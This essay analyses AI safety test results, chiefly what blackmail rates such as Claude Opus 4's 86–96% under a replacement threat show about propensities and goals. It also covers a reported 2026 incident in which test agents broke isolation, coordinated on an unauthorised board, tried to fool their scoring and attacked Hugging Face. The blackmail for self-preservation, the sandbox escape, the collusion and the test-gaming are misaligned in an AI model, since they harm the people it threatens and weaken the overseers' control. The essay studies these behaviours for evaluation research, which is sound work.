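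When the only pressure was a threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs and GPT-4.1 in none. Both models read the same emails, so the difference must come from the sampling settings or from something in the models. If it comes from the models, we can speak of Claude Opus 4's propensity to blackmail, but only relative to other models and under these conditions. We still can't say what share of the 86% is due to the model, because the rate depends on the model and its circumstances together, just as a rectangle's area depends on both its width and its height.

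The phrase "under these conditions" leaves us to choose which conditions count. The Stanford entry on probability uses the example of its author's chance of living to 80. He belongs to the class of males, the class of non-smokers, and the class of philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the proportion who reach 80 presumably differs from class to class. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which class to use the reference-class problem.

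A run of the blackmail test also belongs to many classes. It is one of the runs on this exact prompt, the runs in which a newer system is about to replace the model, the runs in which the model handles a company's email, and all the runs anyone ever makes with the model. The blackmail rate could be 96% in the narrowest class and close to zero in the widest, so "How likely is this model to blackmail?" has no single answer until someone specifies the class.

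The exact prompt is the easiest class to define but has little predictive use, since hardly anyone will send those emails again. A wider class is more useful, but someone has to decide what belongs in it. The Stanford entry illustrates a careless choice with a class made up of the entry's author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Half of its members are under seven feet tall, yet it would be odd to conclude that the author's probability of being under seven feet is one half. An average over a benchmark of unrelated scenarios may have the same problem. It is informative about the model only if the model has some property that affects its behaviour across those scenarios, which philosophers call a disposition.

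### What can hide or imitate a disposition

The standard example of a disposition is fragility, which a glass has even if nobody ever strikes it. According to the simple conditional analysis, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. A fragile glass is one that would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects three kinds of counterexample to this analysis, and each has a counterpart in model testing.

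With a fink, the test condition itself gives the object the disposition or takes it away. For example, a dead wire may be attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is dead now, but it would conduct if touched. The device can also work in reverse and make a live wire dead at the moment of contact. A company could do something similar by sending every conversation that mentions a shutdown to a second, more carefully trained model. If the service is treated as one object, it would lose any tendency to blackmail at the moment that would have revealed it.

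A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. For example, packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Software that deletes threatening emails before they go out would mask a model's disposition to blackmail. Safety training may also act as a mask, or it may remove the disposition, and a low rate of blackmail is consistent with either.

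A mimicker makes something behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a model asked to write a villain's next email for a thriller will produce a threat, but few people would call the model a blackmailer for that. People who object that the blackmail scenario was contrived are partly objecting that it may be a mimicker.

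Lewis revised the simple analysis to deal with finks by requiring the object to have some intrinsic property that, if the object kept it for long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the response. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the weights, which stay fixed throughout a run. The revision doesn't exclude mimickers, because the dish's own structure helps to produce the sound that leads to its destruction. Lewis answers that a fragile thing must break through a certain direct and standard process. But there is no agreed standard process for blackmail. It might be reasoning from a threat to the model's operation, but a model can write the same email by continuing a story that seems to call for blackmail. So a count of threats doesn't settle whether a model is disposed to make them unless we also know something about how it produced them.

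The philosophers Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis by specifying the condition more fully. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, rather than simply when struck. The same approach works for a model that blackmails only when nobody has forbidden it. The model is disposed to blackmail under threat alone, but not under threat and prohibition together. This approach is useful for test reports because it makes the conditions part of the claim.

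The drawback is that dispositions no longer belong to the object alone. The packed glass and an unpacked duplicate would have different dispositions, and so would two copies of the same weights if one company's prompt contained the prohibition and another's didn't. That is awkward for someone who wants to know what training did to the weights, but it may not matter to someone who has to approve a particular deployment.

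### A suitable proportion of cases

A concrete block that would shatter only if it fell on one corner at one precise angle has a weak spot, but nobody would call it fragile. Manley and Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), list such "Achilles' heels" among five problems that remain for conditional analyses after the repairs for finks and masks. Another is that dispositions come in degrees. One glass can be more fragile than another, but "it would break if struck" is either true or false.

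Their proposal replaces the single conditional with many precise ones. For a glass, these might cover different heights, surfaces and angles of impact. An object has the disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of these cases. The block breaks in too few of them to count as fragile. One glass is more fragile than another if it breaks in more of them.

On this account, a scenario that researchers reached by revising hundreds of prompts may be like the concrete block's bad corner. The block breaks nearly every time it lands on that corner, so a rate of 96% doesn't count against this possibility.

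Ordinary sentences about habits suggest that a behaviour doesn't have to occur in any fixed proportion of cases to count as a propensity. "She smokes" is true of a woman who smokes five cigarettes a day, although at most moments she isn't smoking, and it is false of someone who smoked once at a wedding. "That dog bites" can be true of a dog that has bitten two people in five years, though it has met thousands. Listeners accept the second sentence on much less evidence because they want to know whether to keep their hands away, and because most dogs don't bite anyone.

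"This model blackmails" is like the sentence about the dog. It would be a fair warning if a model sent threats in 2% of runs under ordinary workplace pressure, even though the model behaved well in the other 98%.

People also excuse some acts as out of character. Suppose a patient man shouts at a nurse on the night his daughter is in intensive care. His friends won't call him bad-tempered, both because he rarely shouts and because almost anyone would in those circumstances. He might shout every time if that night were repeated, and it would still be out of character. Blackmail could likewise be out of character for a model that blackmails in 96% of samples from an extreme scenario. The excuse is weaker if others in the same position behave better, as seven of the 16 models did under the threat alone.

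### Traits as distributions

Psychologists have argued for decades about how well a person's behaviour in one situation predicts their behaviour in another. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) set off much of the dispute. He reviewed studies that measured the same people in different situations and found that the correlations rarely exceeded about 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A child who cheats on a test, for example, may be honest at home. Some readers concluded that traits such as honesty hardly exist.

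For *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), William Fleeson had people report their current behaviour several times a day for two to three weeks. The typical participant showed nearly every level of every trait, so even quiet people were sometimes talkative. Yet each person's average was almost perfectly stable, as was how much they varied. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of behaviour, with a centre and a spread. On this view, a single talkative afternoon is weak evidence about whether someone is an extravert, though it isn't a measurement error.

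Some of the variation in behaviour depends on the situation. Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994) observed children at a summer camp and found stable patterns of the form "if this happens, then the child does that". Two children could be equally aggressive on average, though one became aggressive when an adult warned them and the other when another child approached.

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues for a similar standard in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Zare's standard requires both outputs that evaluators approve of and evidence that a model's dispositions stay stable when its inputs and incentives change.

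One advantage of studying models rather than people is that a tester can give a model exactly the same situation a hundred times, and so separate variation within a situation from variation between situations. A psychologist who sees a child hit someone on Monday and not on Tuesday can't be sure whether a small difference in the situation was responsible, because nobody can put the child through the same moment twice.

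### Two models that both average 20%

Suppose model A blackmails in 20% of runs on every scenario in a large collection, while model B always blackmails on 20% of the scenarios and never on the rest. If a tester picks a scenario at random and runs either model once, the chance of blackmail is 20%.

Score a run $X = 1$ for blackmail and $X = 0$ for anything else, and let $p_s$ be the model's rate on scenario $s$. The variance of the score, which measures how much it varies from run to run across the collection, has two parts:

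$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\operatorname{E}[\,p_s(1-p_s)\,]}_{\text{within scenarios}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_s)}_{\text{between scenarios}}$$

The first part is the average variation among runs on the same scenario, and the second is the variation in the rate from one scenario to another. For model A, $p_s$ is 0.2 everywhere, so the first part is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ and the second is zero. For model B, $p_s$ is always 0 or 1, so the first part is zero. The second is

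$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.2)^2 + 0.8 \times (0 - 0.2)^2 = 0.16.$$

The average and the total variance are the same for both models, but they predict different things about a new scenario from the same collection:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within scenarios | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance between scenarios | 0 | 0.16 |
| Chance of blackmail in one run | 20% | 20% |
| Chance in a second run, if the first contained blackmail | 20% | 100% |
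| Chance of at least one case in ten runs | 89% | 20% |

One run without a threat is enough to show that a scenario is safe with model B, but it shows very little about model A. A company that sets ten copies of model A to work on the same job should expect at least one threat. With model B, an investigator can also look for what the scenarios that produce threats have in common, which might be a danger to some goal or a phrase that happens to occur in a fifth of the prompts.

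A tester cannot tell which kind of model they have from one scenario, because repeated runs on it don't show how $p_s$ varies across scenarios. In a single run, both models are equally likely to blackmail. A hundred runs would distinguish A from B if those were the only possibilities, since B never blackmails in 20 runs out of 100. But 20 in 100 also fits a model that blackmails in 20% of runs on this scenario and in either all or none on every other. Similarly, 100 in 100 fits both B and a model that blackmails in every run on every scenario.

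Running many scenarios once each doesn't help either, because both models would then blackmail in about 20 runs out of 100. The tester needs several scenarios and at least two runs on each. With two runs, model B always does the same thing twice, and model A does so with probability $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$. The chance that model A's two runs would match on all 20 scenarios is $0.68^{20}$, or about 1 in 2,200, so forty runs arranged this way are enough to tell the two patterns apart.

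The split also determines how far a tester can trust an average. For $S$ scenarios drawn at random, with $n$ runs on each, the standard error of the average rate (its typical distance from the true average) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_s)}{S} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[\,p_s(1-p_s)\,]}{Sn}}.$$

With five scenarios and 100 runs on each, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for model A and 18 for model B. B's 500 runs give no more precise an estimate than five would.

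Real models probably fall somewhere in between. In the three conditions of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 had rates of 96%, 86% and 0%. If we weight the conditions equally, about 78% of the variance lies between them, so the model looks more like B. For GPT-4.1, with rates of 80%, 0% and 0%, the share is about 73%. But the researchers designed those conditions to switch the behaviour on and off, so these figures partly reflect the design. A fair estimate would need scenarios chosen without regard to their effect on the behaviour.

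The idea of a suitable proportion needs refining to handle this example. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, argues that Manley and Wasserman's conditionals must be maximally specific. For a language model, a maximally specific case would include the random seed, so each case would either end in blackmail or not. Models A and B would both blackmail in 20% of cases and count as equally disposed to it. To preserve the difference between them, we have to separate the scenario from the seed and find the rate of blackmail in each scenario before averaging. This seems reasonable, since we wouldn't ordinarily regard a new seed as a change in the model's circumstances.

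### Which scenarios count

The example assumed a collection of scenarios, but no agreed collection exists for real models. This matters less for glasses, because people roughly agree on how glasses get knocked and dropped, whereas they have no such shared sense for prompts. Counting every possible prompt equally doesn't work, since most strings of tokens are gibberish. Counting every published scenario equally makes the result depend on what researchers happened to write, and fifty variants of the email story would together count fifty times as much as a single scenario about a coding job. A critic can fairly object that a model's "general propensity to blackmail" is then an artefact of which scenarios were included.

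One reply is to weight each scenario by how often it is likely to occur in real use. With weights $w_s$ that add up to 1, the overall rate is $\sum_s w_s p_s$. Suppose a model never blackmails in routine work, but does so in 5% of runs when colleagues openly argue about replacing it and in 96% of runs on a scenario like Anthropic's. The plain average is about 34%. If these situations make up 99.9%, 0.09% and 0.01% of use, the weighted average is about 0.014%. At a million runs a day, that is still around 140 cases of blackmail daily.

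Weighting scenarios by their expected use is right for predicting incidents, but the weights are hard to know. Companies find new uses for a model after its release, and hostile users look for the scenarios where the behaviour is most frequent. The weighted rate also changes when the customers change, even if the model stays the same. An insurer would want the rate to change in this way, but it is odd for a claim about what the model is like to depend on who its customers are.

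Weighting by severity accounts for some acts being much worse than others. A rare tendency to let someone die may matter more than a common tendency to send rude emails, and a developer deciding on a release should consider this. But the weighted result measures harm, so it can rise because a new scenario has a worse outcome, even if the model behaves no differently. It also has to include an estimate of how often each scenario occurs, or a situation that nobody expects to arise could dominate the total.

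The remaining option is to report the whole profile, with the rate, the number of runs and a description for each scenario, and leave the averaging to the reader. Models A and B look completely different in such a report, and an insurer and a developer can each apply their own weights to it. Whoever writes the report still chooses the scenarios, and forty stories about replacement would make the profile lopsided, but readers could see that. The profile is also the most useful of the three options for questions about goals. If a model has the goal of surviving, its rates should be higher in some scenarios than in others, and an average can't show whether they are.

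## What it takes to have a goal, and what would have it

A goal of staying in operation predicts a wider range of acts than a propensity to blackmail, which predicts only blackmail. A model with that goal might threaten an executive who has a secret, delete a scheduled shutdown job if it can reach the scheduler, and argue politely if the person in charge seems open to argument. The goal explains all three acts, whereas a list of propensities would need a separate entry for each. The goal also predicts when the threats should stop. Once the executive has cancelled the shutdown, a threat no longer helps the model stay in operation, so a model that still sends one is probably not acting for that reason.

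Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate the difference with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. The dog may want the owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. The whining is probably a learned response if the dog keeps doing it, but if the dog changes tactics, it seems to be adjusting its behaviour to achieve a goal.

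A goal doesn't usually determine a single act. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Real Patterns* (1991), knowing that chess players want to win usually rules out only about 90% of their legal moves, which leaves about three in a position with thirty. A player who reached this position many times might choose a particular one of them in a fifth of the games and still want to win every game.

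A model that resorts to blackmail in 20 of 100 runs could therefore be aiming to survive in all of them, provided that it tries to avoid the shutdown in other ways in the other 80, such as through appeals, delays or leaks. If it only writes handover notes in those 80 runs, the aim is much harder to find in them. Researchers should therefore read those runs before asking whether a 20% blackmail rate is enough to ascribe a goal.

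### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Dennett's account of goals is a form of interpretationism. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it would believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Interpretationists hold that a thing has a goal if this method predicts its behaviour well, whatever its inner workings. Smith and colleagues take this view of language models. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) opens with systems whose behaviour people can predict this way "at least sometimes", which allows for some predictions to fail.

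Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can cut open a chair and find its centre of gravity, but engineers have good reason to talk about it. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. On this view, ascribing a goal is justified only if it is useful.

Dennett makes the idea precise with a picture of 900 dots. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white, so that five black bars appear, and then changes some of the dots at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. For Dennett, a pattern in the data is real if some description of the data is shorter than that, for instance "black and white bars, except at the following dots". The list of exceptions grows with the noise. If a fraction $q$ of the dots is wrong, an efficient list takes about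 $900\,H(q)$ bits, where

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

If a quarter of the dots are wrong, this takes about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern. If half of them are wrong, it takes 900 bits, and mentioning the bars saves no bits.

The same calculation applies to a record of test runs. Noting whether each of 100 runs contains blackmail takes 100 bits, but if everyone knows that the rate is 20%, an efficient code needs only about 72. This saving comes from the rate alone. On a single scenario, ascribing a goal cannot shorten the code further or help anyone predict in advance which runs will contain blackmail, because all the runs start from the same prompt and differ only through random draws.

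Ascribing a goal can help predict what the model will do within a run already under way. Once the model's reasoning treats the shutdown as a danger to avert, a reader who ascribes the aim of preventing it can predict whom the model will write to, what it will demand, and that its deadline will fall before the shutdown. This is a real pattern by Dennett's standard, but it supports only an apparent goal, one that makes sense of that run.

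Ascribing a standing goal to a model has to help predict its behaviour in other scenarios. Suppose a model blackmails in 20% of runs across many scenarios, half of which threaten its continued operation. One forecaster knows only this average, while another ascribes a goal of survival to the model and so expects blackmail in 38% of runs with a threat and 2% of runs without one. If those figures are right, the second forecaster can record the outcomes of 100 runs in about 55 bits instead of 72. Over a few thousand runs, this saving far outweighs the few words needed to state the goal, so the pattern is real even though most runs under threat contain no blackmail.

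A list of the rates in all the tested scenarios would predict behaviour in those scenarios as well as ascribing the goal does, but it wouldn't help with a new scenario. To predict behaviour there, someone who ascribes the goal only has to check whether the scenario threatens the model.

On this account, there may be no fact about which of two goals a model really has, beyond how well each predicts its behaviour. Some people find this hard to accept. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong. In the same way, "it wants to survive, with many lapses" and "it wants to finish its task, and resists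 when a shutdown would prevent that" might both predict a model's behaviour better than chance. An interpretationist can prefer whichever predicts better for the purpose at hand.

### Goals as internal states

Representational accounts require something inside the system that encodes the goal. Dennett reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that we could learn nothing about real beliefs from patterns in people's behaviour unless these were also patterns of structures in the brain. On this view, behaviour looks untidy because lapses and other accidents partly hide an orderly process underneath.

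To have a goal, a model must have an internal state that encodes an end, such as survival, and drives the model's actions. Encoding the end is not enough, because a model has to represent survival just to understand a novel about a shipwreck. A researcher who found an internal state that tracks talk of survival would have found a concept, but would still need to show that it makes the model act.

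Smith and colleagues borrow an extreme case from the philosopher Ned Block that helps show why it matters what is inside a system. In this case, a program is an enormous table that stores a response for every possible input. If somebody copied the responses from a scheming model, the table would behave exactly like that model. An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour seems forced to credit the table with the same goals. A representationalist can deny that it has them, because nothing in the table connects one devious response with another.

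Dennett replies to Fodor that order in behaviour need not come from an orderly process. Many small causes can add up to something close to an ideal pattern, just as the design of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics although the wing contains no statement of them. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often uses discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. The program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because its search through possible moves can find each one separately. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour can lack a shared internal cause.

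For a representationalist, a 20% blackmail rate leaves three possibilities open. Suppose researchers could check every run for a state that encodes survival and drives action:

- They might find it in all hundred runs, with something stronger usually opposing it. The model would then have a goal of survival that prevails in a fifth of runs.
- They might find it only in the twenty runs with blackmail, in which case those runs had the goal and the others didn't.
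- They might find twenty threats with no such state behind them. There would then be no goal of survival, however much the threats resembled each other.

The accounts differ less in practice than in principle. A state that drives action ought to leave a pattern in behaviour, so anyone who claims that a model has a goal in Fodor's sense should also expect the model to pass Dennett's test. The internal state would give a further reason to expect the pattern to continue in situations unlike any that testers have tried, because the same cause would be present. An interpretationist can rely only on how well the ascription has predicted behaviour so far. Smith and colleagues, though interpretationists themselves, allow that an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief, but deny that it is necessary.

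### Why the act alone is not enough

We usually explain an action by combining a belief with a desire. If a dog wants food and thinks that nobody is watching the table, it will probably take the sausage. Smith and colleagues call beliefs, desires and actions an "intentional triad", and point out that we can often infer the third if we know any two. With animals we can usually guess the desire, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. We can then infer something about what the dog believes from its behaviour.

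With a language model, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, so the same action fits several pairs:

| What the model takes the emails to be | What a threat would then be an attempt to do |
|---|---|
| Real, with a shutdown that is about to end its operation | Stay in operation |
| Real, with a shutdown that would damage the company | Protect the company |
| A story or exercise that calls for a villain | Write what the story needs |

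A run in which the model accepts the shutdown is just as ambiguous. The model may not mind being replaced, or it may mind but believe that resistance would fail.

One solution would be to establish the model's beliefs separately, but prompts can change them. Smith and colleagues looked at a published honesty test in which the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, with the agent snapping to attention before he lies. When they asked the model who would be most likely to write prompts like this, it very often guessed a researcher in AI or AI safety. They warn that the question may have drawn the model's attention to how artificial the scenario was, so the answer doesn't establish what the model believed while playing the agent.

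Agents offer better evidence than chat models in that we can compare their statements with their actions. In a conversation, we have only a model's statements, and if two conflict, it is unclear which reflects a belief. If an agent says it accepts a shutdown and then alters the scheduler, most people would trust the act over the statement. But the act would show only that the statement was unreliable, and several beliefs and goals could still explain the act.

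### The weights or the policy

The claim "the model wants to survive" leaves unclear what has the goal. The weights are the obvious candidate for having a standing goal, because training changes them and they then stay the same from run to run. But if the weights have such a goal, they have it in every run, including the eighty without blackmail.

The policy the weights produce is also very broad. Depending on the prompt, it can write a blackmailer's email, the victim's reply or the police report, and no ordinary goal predicts all of these. Some suggest a model's goal is to do well on its training objective, which for much of its training is to predict the next token. Smith and colleagues find this too abstract to count as a psychological drive. They compare it to the claim that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, which may be true in a sense, although animals don't particularly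 think about it.

A representationalist could still say that a goal is stored in the weights, as a tendency to form a certain aim when the prompt makes it relevant. But the difference in behaviour between Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 when they are threatened only with replacement doesn't show that Claude Opus 4's weights contain a goal. The two models might differ only in the kind of character they tend to portray when a prompt describes a threatened AI.

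### The character

According to the role-play account, which Murray Shanahan and colleagues set out in an early form in 2023, a language model's output portrays a character, and words such as "believes" and "wants" apply to the character. The helpful assistant that most people talk to is one such character, and a prompt can call up others. A model can portray a character who wants revenge without itself wanting revenge, much as a novelist can.

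Models give up some characters more readily than others. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini after the honesty test that it could stop role-playing, and asked about itself, it almost always dropped the role and identified itself as Gemini. When they instead told it in the system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer, it usually kept that identity and gave it up only under strong evidence or heavy pressure. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, we can't assume that the default assistant is always present behind a role.

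Summerfield and colleagues complain that the blackmail study's scenario was contrived, and separately use the role-play account against the study. They compare a model to an accomplished actor who can play an autocrat, a gangster or a charlatan. The character's willingness to kneecap rivals on stage reveals nothing fundamental about what the actor wants, and doesn't predict how the actor will behave elsewhere. They also argue that models have no unique character of their own, and so doubt even the claim that a model "pretends" to share its trainers' aims, since pretending requires an identity of one's own.

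These two arguments don't fit together very well. An actor who plays a gangster has a life outside the role, but a model that is always in some role does not. If Summerfield and colleagues are right that a model has no identity behind its roles, the goals of its characters may be the only goals to study.

Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agrees with the passage about the actor but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if we can understand models well as playing characters with beliefs and desires, then it is appropriate to describe those characters in those terms. The default assistant matters most for safety because it is the character people mostly get when they use a model.

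Both sides make concessions. Hubinger accepts that a character's goals do not imply that the underlying predictor has them, so he does not infer "the weights want to survive" from "the assistant wants to survive". Summerfield and colleagues allow that it may be reasonable to ascribe mental states to a system based on how it functions, but object that many studies use such language without supporting evidence. Their analogy also assumes that the gangster on stage is willing to hurt people.

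Their remaining disagreement is partly about an empirical question, which character the blackmail scenario brought out. The prompt calls the model Alex and gives it a job, a goal and an enemy. If Alex is the default assistant under another name, the threats are evidence about the assistant that handles real companies' email. If Alex is closer to a rogue computer from a film, they are evidence about a role that few customers will ask for. Hubinger's reply shows that the assistant's goals would matter, but not that the experiment measured them.

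The comparison with an actor also fails because a model's role-play can have real consequences. A stage gun is a prop, and the audience knows it. But when a model writes a threatening email as a tool call, the surrounding software sends it, whether the model was portraying a villain or protecting itself. The distinction hardly matters to the recipient, but it is important for predicting the model's next email, because a model that was only playing a villain should stop when the prompt no longer suggests one.

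### The single run

A single run can have an aim in a fairly full sense. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 weighed five responses to the shutdown and chose a threat as a means to an end, and the whole run, from the first email to the last, is one continuous text. Summerfield and colleagues accept that agents already form goals nobody gave them, at least in the modest sense that a coding agent may decide to download a software library to finish its task.

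If the goal belongs to the individual run, a rate of 20% is easy to interpret. Out of a hundred runs, twenty had the aim of avoiding shutdown and eighty had some other aim, just as twenty employees in a hundred might want a transfer. We don't have to explain how a goal could be absent most of the time. However, the goal ends with the run. A tester can use it to predict the rest of that run, but has only the rate to predict a new one.

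Even within a run, the first plausible aim may be wrong. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user claims to be making a biological weapon, asks a multiple-choice question, and insists on a single letter as the answer. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to mislead the user. But it then frequently added an explanation that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model bent on deceit would hardly announce it, and they suspect that the wrong letter was a compromise between refusing and following the instruction. (They also mention another possibility, that the model was trying to deceive but could not suppress its disclaimer.)

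### A group of interacting runs

In the blackmail experiments, no run could read any other, but agents did communicate in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 came to use a shared message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

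It is tempting to read 700 out of 1,200 as a rate of 58%, like the rates in the blackmail study. But the share depends heavily on which agents we count:

| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched on the test (tens of thousands) | Under 4% |
| Agents that used the board during the investigation period (about 1,200) | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack began (533) | Over 90% |

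A more serious problem is that the agents influenced each other. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed on the board that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked, then rose to over 90% within hours. Many agents changed course because of the same message, so their decisions were not independent evidence about what the model tends to do.

Statisticians measure this loss of information with an effective sample size. If any two agents' decisions have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ agents give about as much information about the underlying rate as

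$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,200 agents, a correlation of only 0.01 reduces the effective number to about 92, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces it to about 10. Nobody can estimate the correlation from this incident, because it happened once, on one board. If OpenAI had repeated the same week with different random draws, the crucial discovery might have come on the first day or not at all, and the share could have been close to zero or close to 100%.

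Some of the evidence fits well with the group having a goal of its own. The agents divided the work among themselves, and one sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. An agent near the end of its run passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, so the project continued after the run that began it had ended. Some agents risked ruining their own test results to gather information for the rest. One wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently decided to go ahead. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by this readiness to sacrifice for the greater good.

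On an interpretationist view, a group goal is real if it helps to predict what the agents do, and it seems to. Someone who thought each agent cared only about its own score would not have expected any of them to risk that score for the others. A representationalist might also find a group easier to examine than a model, because the group's aims were written down in messages and investigators could trace how agents read an assignment and acted on it. It is harder to say whether a message board can count as part of one system's inner workings.

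A simpler explanation is that the agents had similar aims and found it useful to cooperate. Nearly all of them were trying to pass the test, often on tasks that turned out to be impossible, and a general way to fool the scoring system would have helped them all. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found an interest in the scoring system in 97 cases, and a wish to help peers or the collective in only 21. The researchers did not check these classifications closely, and the model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models involved in the attack.

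The sacrifices are also weaker evidence than they look. Several of the agents that agreed to them believed their own tests were already lost, so they had little to give up. Another agent hesitated because it still had a large budget left, but agreed after others urged it to and it reasoned that its own prospects might be near zero.

Even the agents' willingness to help each other may be a trait of the policy, since about 95% of the agents in the attack were runs of a single internal model. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had in some cases included collaboration with other agents, and the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. A general tendency to cooperate with whoever sends a request could produce much of what looks like devotion to a collective.

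The incident still shows why testing agents in isolation can miss behaviour that appears when they interact. An agent that would never have looked for a way into Hugging Face on its own might join an attack once another agent had found a way in and asked for help. A tester who ran that agent alone a hundred times might record no attacks, which would be accurate for those conditions but would not predict what the agent does when a thousand others can write to it.

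## Explanations that predict the same fraction

Suppose a tester runs one scenario 100 times independently, and the model blackmails someone in 20 of the runs. At least four explanations fit this count. The model may have the same goal in every run and choose its actions with some randomness. It may have different goals in different runs, with only some of those goals favouring blackmail. It may have the same goal throughout but different beliefs, for instance about whether the emails in the scenario are real. Or it may have no goal, and the threats may come from continuing a familiar kind of story or from inconsistency.

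Each of these explanations is consistent with any rate from 0 to 100%, so the rate alone isn't evidence for one over another. They differ in what they imply about the other 80 runs and about further decisions.

### One goal and noisy choice

Economists often describe people as usually, but not always, taking the option they value more. If $U_1$ is the value of blackmail to the agent and $U_2$ the value of accepting the shutdown, a standard formula gives the probability of blackmail as

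$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(U_1 - U_2)}}.$$

The number $b$ measures how closely the agent's choices follow its values. At $b = 0$ it picks either option with equal probability, and at a very high $b$ it nearly always takes the better one. This is the softmax formula again, applied to two actions instead of a vocabulary of tokens, with $b$ in place of $1/T$.

Solving for the difference in value gives

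$$b(U_1 - U_2) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A rate of 20% has log-odds of $\ln 0.25$, or about −1.39. Claude Opus 4's rate of 96% has log-odds of $\ln 24$, or about +3.18, and the 37% rate that remained after Anthropic prohibited the behaviour has log-odds of about −0.53.

On this explanation, a model that blackmails in a fifth of runs values blackmail less than the alternative, and does it only because its choices are noisy. A 20% rate is therefore inconsistent with the model wanting to survive and considering blackmail the best way to do so, because such a model would blackmail in more than half of its runs. The model with the 20% rate might still place some value on survival, but something else it values would have to outweigh that.

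The size of the number is harder to interpret, because the rate determines only the product of $b$ and the difference in value. A mild dislike of blackmail with fairly steady choices gives the same −1.39 as a strong dislike with erratic choices.

Even the sign of the inferred preference depends on how the tester counts the options. Suppose the other 80 runs divide evenly among eight distinct responses, such as writing handover notes, appealing to the chief executive or asking Kyle for a delay. Each occurs in 10% of runs, compared with 20% for blackmail, so blackmail has the highest inferred value, ahead of each alternative by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the tester merges the eight into "no blackmail", blackmail has the lower value of the two options.

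The agent may also fail to notice an option. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure can reflect a lack of capability instead of the absence of a goal. To blackmail Kyle, a model has to work out that he is having an affair and that this gives it leverage. If it did so in only 25 runs and blackmailed him in 20 of them, its blackmail rate in those runs would be 80%, and the number would be +1.39 instead of −1.39. A tester can partly check this by looking for mentions of the affair in the model's reasoning from runs without blackmail.

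The formula applies literally to language models. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that softmax sampling is mathematically the same as adding a random amount, drawn from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, to every token's score and taking the token with the highest total. Economists call this a random utility model, because each option's value includes a random part. We can therefore always describe a sampled token as the choice of an agent with fixed values and noisy judgement.

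But that description would be just as accurate for a network with random weights, since it too turns scores into probabilities through the softmax. The equivalence therefore can't be evidence that a model has a goal. A blackmail run also contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, and none of their scores is the value of blackmail.

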